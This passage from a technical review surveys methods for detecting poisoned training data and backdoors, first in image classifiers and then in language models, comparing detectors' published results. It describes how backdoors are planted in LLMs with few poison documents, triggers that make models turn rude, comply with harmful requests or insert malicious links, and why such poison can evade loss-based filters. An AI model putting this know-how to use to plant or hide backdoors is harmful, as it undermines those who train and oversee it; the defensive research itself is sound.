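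The detector built on this assumption needs no clean set, but it requires a great deal of computation. Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 small networks on random halves of CIFAR-10. For each image, they fitted a linear formula that predicts a network's output on that image from which images were in its training half. Poison samples raise one another's outputs, so the detector searches for a group of images with large effects on each other. An exact search is infeasible, so the detector starts from many random groups and improves each by swapping images in and out. It flags as suspect the images that appear most often in the resulting groups.

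They tested eight attack settings with poison rates from 1.5% to 10%, half of them clean-label. After removing the top 10% of suspects (20% in one setting) and retraining, the models' accuracy on triggered images was less than one percentage point below their accuracy on ordinary images. The deletions lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. All the poison rates tested were far above the 0.05% used by Narcissus.

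The assumption held clearly in seven of the eight settings. The researchers tested it by using the true list of poison samples to compute how strongly the trigger affected each image, then measuring how well this separated poison from clean images. The AUROC was at least 97.0% in those seven settings and 60.9% in the eighth (chance is 50%). The eighth was a simple attack with wrong labels and 2,500 poison samples. A random half of the data contained about 1,250 of them, enough for the model to learn the backdoor so thoroughly that one more example made no difference, so the computed trigger strength was close to zero. When the subsets were 30% of the data instead of 50%, the AUROC rose to 99.3%.

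This failure is possible because the argument for the assumption shows only that the curve has to rise steeply somewhere between 0 and *p*, while the defender measures it at a single point. An attacker with plenty of poison can move the steep part away from that point. The researchers could correct the problem because they knew which samples were poison. A defender who didn't know would have to try several subset sizes and train a new collection of networks for each one.

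### The price of staying undetected

Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) argue in *Pick your Poison* that an attacker must trade off avoiding detection against surviving repair. An attacker who "over-poisons" produces a backdoor that survives attempts to repair the model but is usually easier to detect. If the attacker "under-poisons", the attack is harder to detect, but the defender can remove the backdoor with little loss of accuracy. Lukas and Kerschbaum also argue that testing detection and repair separately, as researchers usually do, makes defences look weaker than they are, because a real attacker has to get past both.

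They define robustness through a game. The defender collects *n* clean images and *m* poisoned ones, may filter them, trains a model, repairs it with a small set of trusted images and deploys it. The defence's score is the expected value of

ACC − ASR

measured on the deployed model. Detectability is the defender's ability to judge whether a model was trained on poisoned data. The trade-off therefore concerns the detection of backdoored models, whereas confusion training looks for individual poison samples. The two tasks are related, but a result for one does not automatically carry over to the other.

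Their repair method fine-tunes a copy of the suspect model to make its internal representations as different as possible from the original's while keeping it accurate on the trusted images. Their detection method then looks for patterns that affect the suspect model much more than the repaired one. Comparing the two models avoids a common source of error, because even an unpoisoned network has some patterns that fool it, and those should affect both models about equally.

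The repair worked on all the poisoned models in the study, which covered six attacks, including Adap-Patch, Adap-Blend and WaNet. It needed trusted images equal to 1% of the training set for CIFAR-10 (500 images) and 2.5% for ImageNet (roughly 32,000). Accuracy fell by at most 2%. When Lukas and Kerschbaum varied the number of poison samples, they saw the expected trade-off between robustness and detectability. Attacks on larger models and datasets were easier to detect but harder to repair.

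This gives defenders who screen training data a reason to also repair the model after filtering the data. A few poison samples that escape the detector may leave only a weak backdoor, which fine-tuning on trusted images can remove. Similarly, Pan and colleagues found that unlearning the flagged samples reduced the ASR below 4% even in cases where ASSET had missed much of the poison.

The trade-off was observed in particular attacks and defences, and a better trigger can shift it. Narcissus reaches an ASR of 98% with 25 images, so a small number of poison samples can create a strong backdoor. It was not among the six attacks in the study, so the study doesn't show how well this repair method would work against it. In the experiment by Khaddaj and colleagues, the large amount of poison hid the trigger, reversing the usual relation between quantity and detection.

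An attacker who controls the training has a much easier task. Lukas and Kerschbaum found that changing only a small part of a model's parameters could produce a backdoor that was harder to detect and remove than any they made with poisoned data. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that a malicious trainer can produce a backdoored model that looks exactly like an honestly trained one. Anyone with a secret key can then change an input slightly to get a wrong answer. Checking that the trainer followed the prescribed algorithm does not rule out a backdoor, because the trainer can plant one through the random numbers that the algorithm uses. These results lie outside the threat model for data poisoning, in which the defender trains the model. Lukas and Kerschbaum also note that it is unknown how well such backdoors survive repair.

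## Choosing between detectors: what later comparisons found

Three more groups have since compared confusion training with new detectors of their own. In each study, the new detector outperformed confusion training, which missed all or nearly all of the poison from at least one attack. Because each group was evaluating its own method, the individual failures are more informative than the rankings. The poison rate, the clean set and the kind of backdoor explain many of these failures, but not all.

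### TellTale and the loss curve

TellTale, the detector from Gao and colleagues, uses the curve of a sample's loss over ordinary training. They found that no simple rule about high or low loss would work, because the pattern depends on the attack and differed between Narcissus and a plain white square. When the backdoor worked for only one source class, the curves of poisoned and clean samples overlapped, and the poisoned samples often had the higher loss. The curves still fluctuated differently, most clearly after the model had stopped improving.

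TellTale has four steps:

1. It trains a model in the ordinary way and records the loss on every sample after each pass through the data. Training continues for a while after the validation loss levels off, and TellTale keeps only this last part of the record. In runs of 120 passes on CIFAR-10, it kept the last 25 to 34.
2. An autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and restore it, shortens each curve and removes some of the noise.
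3. A Fourier transform converts the shortened curve into frequencies, each with an amplitude and a phase.
4. A clustering algorithm called DBSCAN groups the samples. It doesn't need to know the number of groups in advance, so a clean dataset can come out as a single group.

In a BadNets-style test, the raw curves of poison and clean samples were thoroughly mixed, and compressing them barely helped. The Fourier transform separated most of the poison samples, and dropping the early passes separated the rest.

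Gao and colleagues report that TellTale had a TPR of at least 95.52% and an FPR of at most 0.61% across all their tests, without any trusted data. Against BadNets on CIFAR-10, at a poison rate of 1%, it caught 99.9% of the poison at an FPR of 0.17%. It therefore flagged about 84 clean images along with nearly 500 poison samples, few enough for an analyst to inspect. The ratio is worse for very small attacks. With only 25 poison samples, an FPR of 0.61% would mean about 305 clean images were flagged. The tests also included audio, text and a regression task, where the model predicts a number instead of a class.

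They claim that ASSET fails on partial backdoors, which work only for certain source classes, and that it flags far too many samples when the dataset is clean. Both claims are plausible given how ASSET works. Partial backdoors usually come with cover samples, which differ from the trusted images about as much as the poison does, so a comparison with trusted images may not tell the two apart. On clean data, ASSET still looks for outliers in every batch and trains the detector to raise their loss, even though those outliers can only be unusual clean images. The second problem matters more to a company that buys data, because most of the datasets it checks will contain no poison. The low FPRs that Pan and colleagues published for ASSET came from poisoned datasets, so they don't show how many samples it flags in clean ones.

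### FLARE and backdoors that are hard to learn

Hou, Luo and colleagues (2024) argue in *FLARE* that existing methods for cleaning datasets implicitly assume that the link between trigger and label is easier to learn than ordinary features. They tested this on BadNets and WaNet, using the usual all-to-one version of each attack, which has a single target class, as well as the all-to-all and untargeted versions. The untargeted version gives each triggered image a random label, so the trained model makes mistakes but the attacker can't choose which.

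During the first ten passes through CIFAR-10, the attack success rate (ASR) of the all-to-one attacks quickly approached 100%. The ASR of the other versions stayed below clean accuracy, and was close to zero for the untargeted attacks. With all-to-one BadNets, the model's prediction for a poisoned image depended on a small area around the trigger and hardly changed when the researchers altered the pixels or the model's weights. With all-to-all and untargeted attacks, the prediction depended on much of the image and was about as easy to change as the prediction for a clean image.

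Confusion training did badly on all-to-all and untargeted attacks. On CIFAR-10 it caught at least 98% of the poison in seven of eight all-to-one attacks, but under 16% in every all-to-all attack and under 11% in every untargeted one. The other four detectors that Hou and colleagues tested as baselines never caught more than 35% of the poison in either group.

The criticism fits ABL better than confusion training, because ABL relies on the model learning poison early. Confusion training could still work on poison that takes many passes to learn, as long as the model fits it after the confusion batches have disrupted the ordinary task. But this requires something other than the image's ordinary content to predict the label, and in an untargeted attack nothing does. The inference model could fit a random label only by memorising the image, which is no easier than memorising a clean one, so confusion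 training should fail on these attacks whatever its settings.

The all-to-all results are harder to interpret. Hou and colleagues measured a TPR of 4.1% for confusion training against all-to-all BadNets, whereas Qi and colleagues had measured 86.6%. The most obvious difference is the poison rate, which was 10% in the newer test and 1% in the older one. Pan and colleagues had already seen confusion training fail at rates of 20% and above. But it worked against most all-to-one attacks at 10%, so the rate could explain the gap only in combination with the type of attack. Hou and colleagues tried lower rates only with their own detector, so a defender who fears an all-to-all attack can't yet rely on the 86.6%.

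The high poison rate probably also explains the one all-to-one failure, a TPR of 0% on the clean-label attack CL. That attack alters only images of the target class, and one class makes up exactly 10% of CIFAR-10, so Hou and colleagues apparently altered every image in it. The undefended model's clean accuracy of 84.2%, about ten percentage points below the usual figure, supports this. Altering every image would have left only one group in the class, and confusion training works by finding a class that contains two different groups.

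In the all-to-all test of ISSBA, the published table gives confusion training and another detector identical TPRs and FPRs to two decimal places, which is probably a copying error. The ASR of an untargeted attack can overstate the poison's effect, because it counts every wrong answer. With the untargeted Blend attack, a model trained on clean CIFAR-10 data misclassified 69.6% of the triggered images, compared with 80.8% for the poisoned model, so the poison added only 11.2 percentage points.

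FLARE, their own detector, needs no trusted images. It trains a model on the suspect data and examines every hidden layer instead of only the last one. Each filter in a layer produces a grid of values for an image, and FLARE keeps the value in that grid that is least likely given the layer's usual mean and variance. It compresses the collected values and splits the whole dataset into two clusters. Poison samples share a trigger, so their cluster should be compact and hold together when the algorithm demands a higher density. FLARE measures this as

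κ = λ_end − λ_start

where λ_start is the density at which the cluster first appears and λ_end the density at which it breaks into smaller ones. It flags the cluster with the larger κ. Deep layers pull the ordinary classes apart, which would create many small clean clusters, so FLARE drops layers from the end until the larger cluster is stable.

FLARE caught at least 95.8% of the poison in 21 of the 22 attacks on CIFAR-10 and 80.5% in the remaining one, untargeted WaNet. Its false positive rate never exceeded 0.27%. On clean CIFAR-10 data, FLARE flagged 0.01% of the images, whereas confusion training flagged 7.9%, or about 3,950. That is more than three times the 2.2% false positive rate that confusion training's developers had reported. On clean data from Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, FLARE flagged 2.9% of the images and confusion training flagged 18.7%.

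### SCR and the size of the clean set

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, repeated each test ten times and compared their detector with eight others, including confusion training and FLARE. SCR trains an ordinary model on the suspect data and tries to rebuild each sample's feature vector from those of trusted images with the same label. The part that it can't rebuild is the residual

r = h − Σⱼ αⱼhⱼ, with every αⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ αⱼ = 1

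where h is the vector of the sample and hⱼ that of trusted image *j*. SCR chooses the weights αⱼ separately for each sample so as to make r as short as possible, with a small penalty on large weights. A mixture of trusted birds can reproduce much of what makes one clean bird differ from another, but it can't reproduce a trigger that none of them carries.

Unusual clean images leave large residuals too, so SCR looks for a direction that many residuals in a class share. It selects classes where this shared shift is much stronger than in the median class, then flags the samples in those classes whose residuals extend far enough in that direction. When Yang and colleagues scored samples by residual length instead, the average TPR on CIFAR-10 fell from 99.7% to 70.2%. When they skipped class selection, the FPR rose to between 47% and 63%.

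Every detector that uses trusted images got 30 per class. The table gives average TPR / FPR in per cent.

| Dataset | Attacks | Trusted images | Confusion training | SCR | Attacks that confusion training missed entirely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 300 | 80.3 / 2.8 | 99.7 / 2.0 | BPP, Adap-Blend |
| CIFAR-100 | 9 | 3,000 | 62.0 / 1.3 | 99.9 / 0.4 | BPP, FTrojan, WaNet |
| Tiny ImageNet | 9 | 6,000 | 87.0 / 1.2 | 99.8 / 0.2 | BAAT |

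BPP reduces the number of colours in an image, FTrojan changes its frequencies, and BAAT is a clean-label attack that uses a meaningful attribute of the image as the trigger.

Confusion training's averages combine two very different kinds of result. Its TPR was 0% over all ten runs in six of the 30 tests and averaged 96.0% in the other 24, which is close to its results in the original study. A total miss usually means that a detector judged the target class clean or lost the backdoor. Against Adap-Blend on CIFAR-10, confusion training flagged about 2,760 clean images and none of the 500 poison samples, so it evidently picked the wrong classes.

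The small clean set doesn't seem to explain these failures, although 300 images is far below confusion training's usual 2,000 for CIFAR-10. With only 250 images, Qi and colleagues had seen a high FPR and little loss of TPR, whereas here the FPR stayed below 6% and some TPRs fell to zero. The worst results also came on CIFAR-100, where confusion training had 3,000 trusted images. The type of trigger doesn't explain the failures either, because confusion training missed all the WaNet poison on CIFAR-100 but caught 96.8% of it on CIFAR-10 and 99.6% on Tiny ImageNet. Confusion training may have failed because its settings, which Qi and colleagues had chosen for other datasets, don't transfer to new ones. That would be a practical weakness, because a defender usually has a new dataset.

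The next table compares confusion training's TPR, in per cent, on seven of the CIFAR-10 attacks that at least two of the groups tested.

| Attack | Qi and colleagues | Hou and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100 | 100 | 95.2 |
| WaNet | 96.5 | 98.4 | 96.8 |
| SIG | 100 | – | 99.4 |
| CL | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| TaCT | 100 | – | 82.7 |
| Adap-Blend | 96.2 | – | 0 |
| All-to-all BadNets | 86.6 | 4.1 | – |

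The groups mostly agree on ordinary attacks with one target class, including Blend and ISSBA, where both later groups measured at least 98%. They disagree about attacks with cover samples and about all-to-all labels, so a defender should check those results on their own data.

FLARE did even worse in another group's tests. Yang and colleagues measured an average TPR of 41.3% on CIFAR-10, 52.7% on CIFAR-100 and 33.3% on Tiny ImageNet. Low poison rates may explain some of this, such as the TPR of 7% against BadNets at a poison rate of 1%. They don't explain the result against ISSBA. FLARE's developers had reported a TPR near 100% against that attack at poison rates from 2% to 10%, but Yang and colleagues measured 0.9% at a rate of 5%, and FLARE flagged half of the clean images. It had probably split the dataset in two and flagged the wrong part.

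SCR has not yet gone through such a retest. Yang and colleagues included only attacks with an ASR above 80% and a single target class. They did not include Narcissus, and their smallest attack used 50 poison samples.

### Faults common to these comparisons

Conflicting results are common in this field. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) surveyed 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025. About 73% of the defences were tested only on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and roughly 20% of the papers used the full ImageNet. About 58% considered an attacker who adapts to the defence, and about 5% reported the running time. Most papers did not discuss how the defence affects a clean dataset.

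Abad and colleagues then ran 15 defences in about 3,000 experiments, and the results depended heavily on the dataset. Meta-Sift, the method for extracting clean data, was the only one that worked on ImageNet, where it kept accuracy at around 70% and the ASR below 1%, but on CIFAR-100 it cut accuracy to about 12%. BaDExpert kept accuracy high on CIFAR-100, but the average ASR was between 67% and 99%, depending on the poison rate. BaDExpert's developers had reported an ASR of about 5% on CIFAR-10. Part of this gap may come from how each group counted rejected inputs, because BaDExpert rejects inputs rather than repairing the model.

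Abad and colleagues used the default settings of every defence and admit that this probably made several look worse than they are. Researchers who tune their own detector but run the others with default settings bias the comparison in their own favour. Abad and colleagues therefore recommend tuning every method with the same effort. They also recommend repeated runs, because the attack success rate varied widely for more than half of the defences when they ran one BadNets test ten times. The ten runs in the SCR study are therefore a strength, but they can't correct for settings that suit one detector better than another.

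The 15 defences did not include confusion training or ASSET, so there is still no large comparison of the two by a group without a detector of its own to promote.

### Several backdoors at once

Most comparisons test one backdoor at a time, but a dataset collected from the internet could contain several, from attackers who don't know about each other. In *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*, Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024) planted seven backdoors in CIFAR-10 and six in GTSRB, each with its own target class. The undefended models learned nearly all of them. On CIFAR-10 the average ASR was 81.1% and clean accuracy was still 91.8%, so checking clean accuracy would not have revealed the backdoors.

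One attack can also make another more effective. On GTSRB, a single-pixel trigger had an ASR of 1% alone and 93.1% alongside the other attacks. Alex and colleagues suggest that another attack, which put a patch in the same corner, had trained the model to respond to that area.

None of the six existing defences worked well. The frequency detector had the lowest average ASR on CIFAR-10, but it deleted so much data that accuracy fell to about 10%, no better than guessing. Spectral Signatures was the best of the usable defences, but its average ASR was still 46.4%, and three of the seven backdoors worked more than 90% of the time. One reason for such failures is that some detectors look for a class that differs from the rest, and poisoned classes no longer stand out if an attacker poisons many of them. SCR may have the same weakness because it picks suspicious classes by comparing them with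 the median class. Yang and colleagues leave attacks with several targets to future work.

Alex and colleagues also found that some kinds of poison are easier to learn than clean images and others are harder. One faint noise pattern was harder at a low poison rate but became easier when they added more of it. Their own detector, BaDLoss, therefore treats any unusual loss curve as suspicious. The defender adds 250 trusted images to the training set, trains for 30 passes and scores each sample *i* by

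(1/*k*) Σ ‖sᵢ − g‖

where sᵢ is the sample's loss curve and the sum runs over the *k* = 50 trusted curves g nearest to it. BaDLoss then deletes the 40% of the dataset with the highest scores.

The average ASR after retraining was 8.0% on CIFAR-10 and 10.3% on GTSRB. For Narcissus, it fell from 99.9% to 7.8%. The weakest results were 33.5% for a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10 and 49.3% for a frequency attack on GTSRB. Accuracy fell by about 3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2 on GTSRB. The CIFAR-10 drop is modest given that at least 16,000 of the 20,000 deleted images were clean, since poison made up only about 8% of the dataset. Alex and colleagues warn that the losses may fall mainly on rare classes, whose loss curves are less stable. They also expect an attacker could choose a trigger and poison rate that imitate the loss curves of clean images, which would threaten TellTale as well.

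They did not test confusion training, which did well in a milder test where Pan and colleagues planted four attacks at once.

### Which detector to use

A defender with labelled data and about 2,000 trusted images can reasonably start with confusion training on a ResNet18. Four other groups have tested it, and their results mostly confirm the original ones for ordinary attacks with one target class. Its total failures on CIFAR-100 are a good reason to test it on planted poison first, especially if the dataset differs from CIFAR-10.

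With fewer trusted images, ASSET is the better choice, since it has worked with as few as ten. SCR is an alternative if the main worry is an attack on a single class, and it flagged nothing in the clean versions of any of the three datasets. But it needs about 30 trusted images per class, which comes to 300 for CIFAR-10 and 30,000 for ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

For a defender with no trusted images, TellTale has the best published results, but they come only from its developers. FLARE did poorly when retested, so it is hard to recommend at low poison rates. The defender could also extract a clean set with Meta-Sift and then run confusion training, but cover samples may end up in that set.

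For unlabelled images, ASSET is the only detector here with good results. For regression, TellTale is the only one with any.

TellTale, FLARE and SCR are better suited to limited computing time because each starts from one ordinary training run and then analyses the training record or the features. Confusion training and ASSET take about twice as much computing time as such a run, or more. The analysis can still be slow on large datasets. In experiments by Abad and colleagues, several defences that cluster features or repeat an optimisation many times did not finish within ten hours.

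The acceptable number of false positives depends on how the defender will use the flagged samples. A defender who only wants a safe training set can usually accept losing 5% of it. Deleting 40% with BaDLoss makes sense only if data are plentiful, several attackers could have contributed and no class is rare. An analyst who wants to find the attacker needs a short list of flagged samples. TellTale and FLARE both kept the FPR below 1% in their developers' main CIFAR-10 tests, but FLARE's average was about 10% in the retest by Yang and colleagues.

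Combining two detectors helps most when they fail on different attacks, which makes confusion training and ASSET a good pair for labelled data. ASSET found nearly all of the Narcissus samples that confusion training missed, while confusion training did well against a partial backdoor, the type of attack on which Gao and colleagues say ASSET fails. To filter a dataset, the defender should delete every sample that either detector flags. At the average FPRs that Pan and colleagues measured (5.0% and 1.5%), this would remove at most 6.5% of the clean images, or about 3,250 in CIFAR-10. None of these comparisons tested the two detectors together, so the expected gain in TPR is inferred from separate results.

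An analyst can instead begin with the samples that both detectors flag. If their false positives were unrelated, both would flag only about 40 clean images in CIFAR-10. The real number is probably higher, because both detectors are likely to flag the same odd images, but it can't exceed 750. An analyst should never use this shorter list to decide what to delete, since it leaves out all the poison that either detector misses. In the Narcissus test, it would have contained none of the 25 poison samples.

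## Screening language-model training data for hidden behaviours

A backdoor can make a language model insult its users, suggest insecure code or praise a politician whenever a certain phrase appears in the prompt. There are no known published attempts to find such backdoors by running confusion training on instruction data (prompts paired with good answers) or preference data (pairs of answers with the better one marked), although a recent preprint could have been missed. Whether the method would work on text depends on how well text meets its requirements, most of which are harder to meet than with images.

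### Wrong answers in place of wrong labels

Confusion training destroys the model's ability to do its ordinary task by giving trusted images wrong labels. This is easy when there are only ten labels, but a language-model prompt has countless wrong answers and usually many right ones. The model's answer will rarely match the training answer word for word, so the detector would have to use the loss on the training answer instead of checking for a match. The last step, which looks for suspicious classes, has no equivalent for language models unless the defender first sorts the answers into groups.

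A defender could build a confusion batch by swapping the answers of trusted examples, so that a question about tax gets an answer about cooking. This breaks the link between prompt and answer, but each answer is still fluent text, and a language model can predict many of its words from the earlier ones. The loss on clean examples might therefore rise only slightly, and the poison would be hard to tell apart from them. Subtracting the loss on the same answer without its prompt might help, because it would isolate what the prompt contributes.

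Random words would do more damage, and probably too much, because a model that can no longer write can't fit the poisoned samples either. A backdoor that makes a model insult people relies on the model's ability to write insults, just as the all-to-all backdoor relies on its ability to recognise cars.

The nearest published relative of such a batch comes from Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, who attach random words to triggers of their own instead of to ordinary prompts. In their tests the attacker had poisoned 20% of Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions with answers. The defender picks four rare letter pairs, such as "mn", inserts each into 1% of the examples and replaces the answers with a fixed string of random words. Training on this mixture is meant to make the model represent the attacker's trigger and the defender's triggers in the same way. The defender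 then fine-tunes the model on 128 trusted examples with the loss

ℓ = CE(*x*, *y*) − λ · log σ(π(*y* | *x*_d) / π(*y*_d | *x*_d))

where CE is the usual loss on prompt *x* and answer *y*, *x*_d is the same prompt with a defensive trigger, *y*_d is the string of random words, π is the probability that the model gives to an answer, σ is the logistic function and λ is 0.1. The second term rewards the model for preferring the normal answer when it sees the defender's trigger. If the two kinds of trigger really share a representation, the attacker's trigger stops working too.

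In a Llama 2 7B model that the attacker had trained to be rude, the method lowered the attack success rate for four kinds of trigger from 83.5–96.3% to at most 0.9%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same 128 examples left the rate above 80% for three of the four. In Qwen3-8B, a newer model, the share of good answers to ordinary prompts fell by 1.4 to 5.5 percentage points. The method cleans a model but doesn't identify the poison samples.

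Preference data may suit confusion training better. Each pair of answers has only two possible labels, so a wrong label is the reverse of the right one, as in the malware dataset on which confusion training worked well. A reward model learns to score answers from such pairs. A defender could train one on trusted pairs with the preference reversed, then check which suspect pairs it still fits. This is only a proposal, and training that disrupts the model's performance on the ordinary task might also remove a backdoor that depends on recognising good answers.

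ASSET's opposed objectives are another option, because they don't require the defender to supply wrong answers. The defender could attach a small classifier to a language model and train it to give nearly equal scores to all classes on trusted examples and uneven scores on suspect ones. Pan and colleagues ran only one test on text, which used film reviews with nonsense words as the trigger, not free-text answers. They also found that confusion training depends heavily on the weights given to the two batches, and nobody knows good settings for text.

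### When the model already knows the behaviour

Even with a good confusion batch, the loss may not reveal the poison. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) describes an attack that teaches a model to refuse requests, and tests a filter that deletes the examples with the highest loss. The test used Llama-7B, fine-tuned on 10,000 examples, of which about 100 were poison. Deleting the half with the highest loss removed 48% of the poison, no better than deleting half at random. Deleting the low-loss half would not have helped either, since it contained only 52% of the poison.

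They suggest that the model had already learned to refuse during its safety training, so the poison was not especially hard to fit. The same could hold for many other behaviours. An image classifier trained from scratch learns a backdoor as something new, but a pretrained language model can already write insults, advertisements and insecure code, so it only has to learn from the poison when to write them.

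Detection is easier if the attacker wants the model to produce one fixed sentence. *ConfGuard* (2025) looks for unusual confidence in the words a model generates, a rough counterpart to a prediction that matches a label. Models also tend to be more confident on text they were trained on, so the researchers checked for false positives on 2,000 training examples in each of several settings. The false positive rate stayed low and was zero in one setting. ConfGuard's three target outputs included a web address and a script. If the attacker instead wants the model to express a general attitude, there is no fixed sentence for this kind of detector to find.

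### Modules that absorb the backdoor

In earlier work on language models, *Setting the Trap* (2023) trains a small module, called a honeypot, to absorb the backdoor so that the main model doesn't learn it. The 2026 decoy branch applies a similar idea to image networks.

*Backdoor Token Unlearning* (2025) also confines the backdoor to a small part of the model. It first trains only the embedding layer on the suspect data. This layer is the table that turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector. Because the rest of the model is fixed, the vectors of the trigger's tokens should change by an unusually large amount. Three rounds of anomaly detection identify these tokens. The method then overwrites the most-changed parts of their vectors with values from a meaningless padding token, and repairs the model with a little clean data.

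A defender could search the training set for the suspicious tokens to get a list of suspect examples, which the honeypot doesn't provide. The approach should work best when the trigger is a rare word, since a sentence structure or writing style used as a trigger has no token of its own.

### Backdoors from 250 documents

The poison rate may be far lower in language-model data than in any image test. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained all four model sizes on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for efficient training, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and twice that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poison documents into the text at random and trained each configuration three times.

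Each poison document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and 400 to 900 random tokens. The trigger was meant to make the model write gibberish. Souly and colleagues measured this by the rise in perplexity, or how unpredictable the generated text is, and counted a rise above 50 as a success. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents were enough even though it was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They made up 0.00016% of its training tokens, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest model.

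The same pattern held when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests if a trigger was present. The number of poison samples mattered much more than the amount of clean data, which ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining persist through the safety training that a commercial model later receives. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German.

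Suppose a developer has 100 million documents, of which 250 are poison, and a detector with an FPR of 2%. The detector would discard about 2 million clean documents. Even if it caught all the poison, only one in 8,000 flagged documents would be poison, compared with one in thirteen in the CIFAR-10 example. The FPR would have to fall to 0.00025% for poison to make up half of the flagged set.

Filtering might still work. Many developers could lose 2% of their text without much harm, and if 100 documents are too few for a backdoor, the detector would only have to catch 150 of the 250. This is a TPR of 60%, which is modest by the standards of image detectors. The loss would be more harmful if the discarded text came mostly from rare languages or specialist subjects, which seems likely because detectors tend to flag unusual examples.

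It would be hard for confusion training to reach even 60%. Its last round uses 1% of the dataset, here a million documents. Even if all 250 poison documents remained, they would make up only 0.025% of that set, compared with 30% in the CIFAR-10 case. To reach 30%, the method would have to narrow the data to about 830 documents without losing any of the poison. The gibberish documents would probably drop out in the first round. Each round keeps the examples with the lowest loss, but no model can predict random tokens, so the loss on these documents stays high however well the model learns the backdoor.

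Using a small model for screening would reduce the computation that confusion training needs. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so training a 600-million-parameter screening model takes about 5% as much computation as training a 13-billion-parameter model on the same text. Confusion training takes the equivalent of two to three and a half training runs, so it would add between 9% and 16% to the computation for the large model. The results of Souly and colleagues suggest that the small model would learn the same backdoor, although they never trained one on so much text for its size.

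Fine-tuning data is a more realistic place to start. Alpaca has about as many examples as CIFAR-10, so screening it with a 2% false positive rate would remove about 1,000 clean examples.

### Who can certify clean text

Most people can check whether a photograph labelled "bird" shows a bird. Language-model training data can be harder to check. Kim and Lee used only 128 trusted examples because a person can read that many, but reading them reveals an unwanted behaviour only if it is visible in the text.

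*PoisonForge* (2026) tests attacks that have no odd trigger phrase to notice, because the task itself activates the behaviour. The attacker adds poisoned prompts and answers, about 1% of the total, to an instruction set, and the trained model then includes the attacker's content in its answers for one kind of task. In a typical configuration, ten poisoned pairs contained about 3,000 of the 171,000 training tokens. The researchers describe the poisoned pairs as indistinguishable from harmless ones. That may be an overstatement, since someone who read all ten together might notice what they have in common, though a reader who saw one or two among a thousand ordinary answers probably wouldn't.

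A defender would therefore have to rely largely on knowing who wrote the text, when, and who could have altered it since. This is difficult for instruction data because much of it comes from other models. For instance, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 generated the Alpaca examples, so anyone who uses them as a clean set also has to trust that model. With image detectors, even a little contamination can spoil a clean set. A difference between trusted and suspect text also does not prove an attack, since a backdoor can look like a natural feature of the data.

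### Traits that only some models pick up

With images, a defender can screen the data with a ResNet18 and then train a much larger network, because both learn the same trigger. Subliminal learning shows that two language models don't always learn the same behaviour from the same data. In experiments by Cloud and colleagues (2025), a student model acquired a teacher model's trait by training on data that the teacher had generated and that was unrelated to the trait. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) recounts that strings of random numbers could give a student a fondness for owls. The effect almost vanished when GPT-4o generated the data and the student was Qwen, a model from a different family.

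The likely explanation is that the teacher and student began with the same parameters. The teacher's preference for owls comes from a small change to those parameters, which slightly affects everything the teacher writes, including numbers. When a student with the same starting parameters learns to imitate the numbers, its parameters move towards the teacher's. In a model with different starting parameters, training on the same numbers causes changes unrelated to owls.

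For a screening model from another family, the poisoned data might therefore contain no signal beyond ordinary numbers. Its loss would fall no faster on the poison than on clean examples, and its internal representations wouldn't separate the two. The defender would have to screen with the same base model that they plan to train, so they couldn't reduce compute by using a smaller one. Even then, individual examples might not stand out, because the trait is spread thinly over thousands of them.

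### Detectors made for text

Most newer work on filtering text looks for more visible poison. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, score each fine-tuning example by its gradient, the change that training on it would make to the model's parameters. They argue that a clean example mostly strengthens patterns the model already has, so its gradient is concentrated in a few directions. A poison sample also trains the model to link a trigger to a response, which spreads the gradient over more directions.

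To measure the spread, they take the gradient of the output layer, keep an eighth of its rows and columns, and compute its 16 largest singular values, which give the strength of the main directions. If *p*ⱼ is the share of direction *j* in their sum, the score is

H = −(1 / log 16) Σ *p*ⱼ log *p*ⱼ

which is close to 0 when a single direction dominates and equals 1 when all 16 are equally strong. The detector places its threshold in the gap between low and high scores, or at 0.7 if there is no clear gap. It needs neither trusted data nor a comparison between examples.

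Zhao and colleagues tested GradSentry on Llama 2 7B with four question-answering datasets and four kinds of trigger, at a poison rate of 10%. It caught every poisoned example in every test, and the ASR after fine-tuning was zero. It also flagged many clean examples. On WebQA, the published scores imply an FPR of roughly 8% to 10%, so nearly half of the flagged examples were harmless. Scoring took 20 to 50 milliseconds per example. At that speed, one machine would need 23 to 58 days to score 100 million documents of similar length, though a defender could divide the work among many machines.

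Every poisoned answer in these attacks ended with the same invitation to click on a malicious link, so a simple search for repeated phrases might also have found them. The task definition in *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (2025) similarly assumes that malicious outputs follow specific patterns. GradSentry's perfect TPR is weak evidence that it would detect attacks with natural, varied answers.

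Poisoned preference data is harder to detect because an attacker may need to change very little. *SAFER* (2025) cites earlier studies in which attackers planted backdoors by poisoning 0.5% of the preference data, or manipulated a model by reversing 0.3% of the preferences. SAFER uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations down into more interpretable features, to find the features behind problematic preferences. Simpler statistics did poorly in *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), which concerns preferences between generated images. The best detector it lists, which measures how far an example lies from the average, caught 6.4% of the poison at a false-positive rate of 1% and 23.8% at 5%.

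### Spectral Signatures on poisoned code

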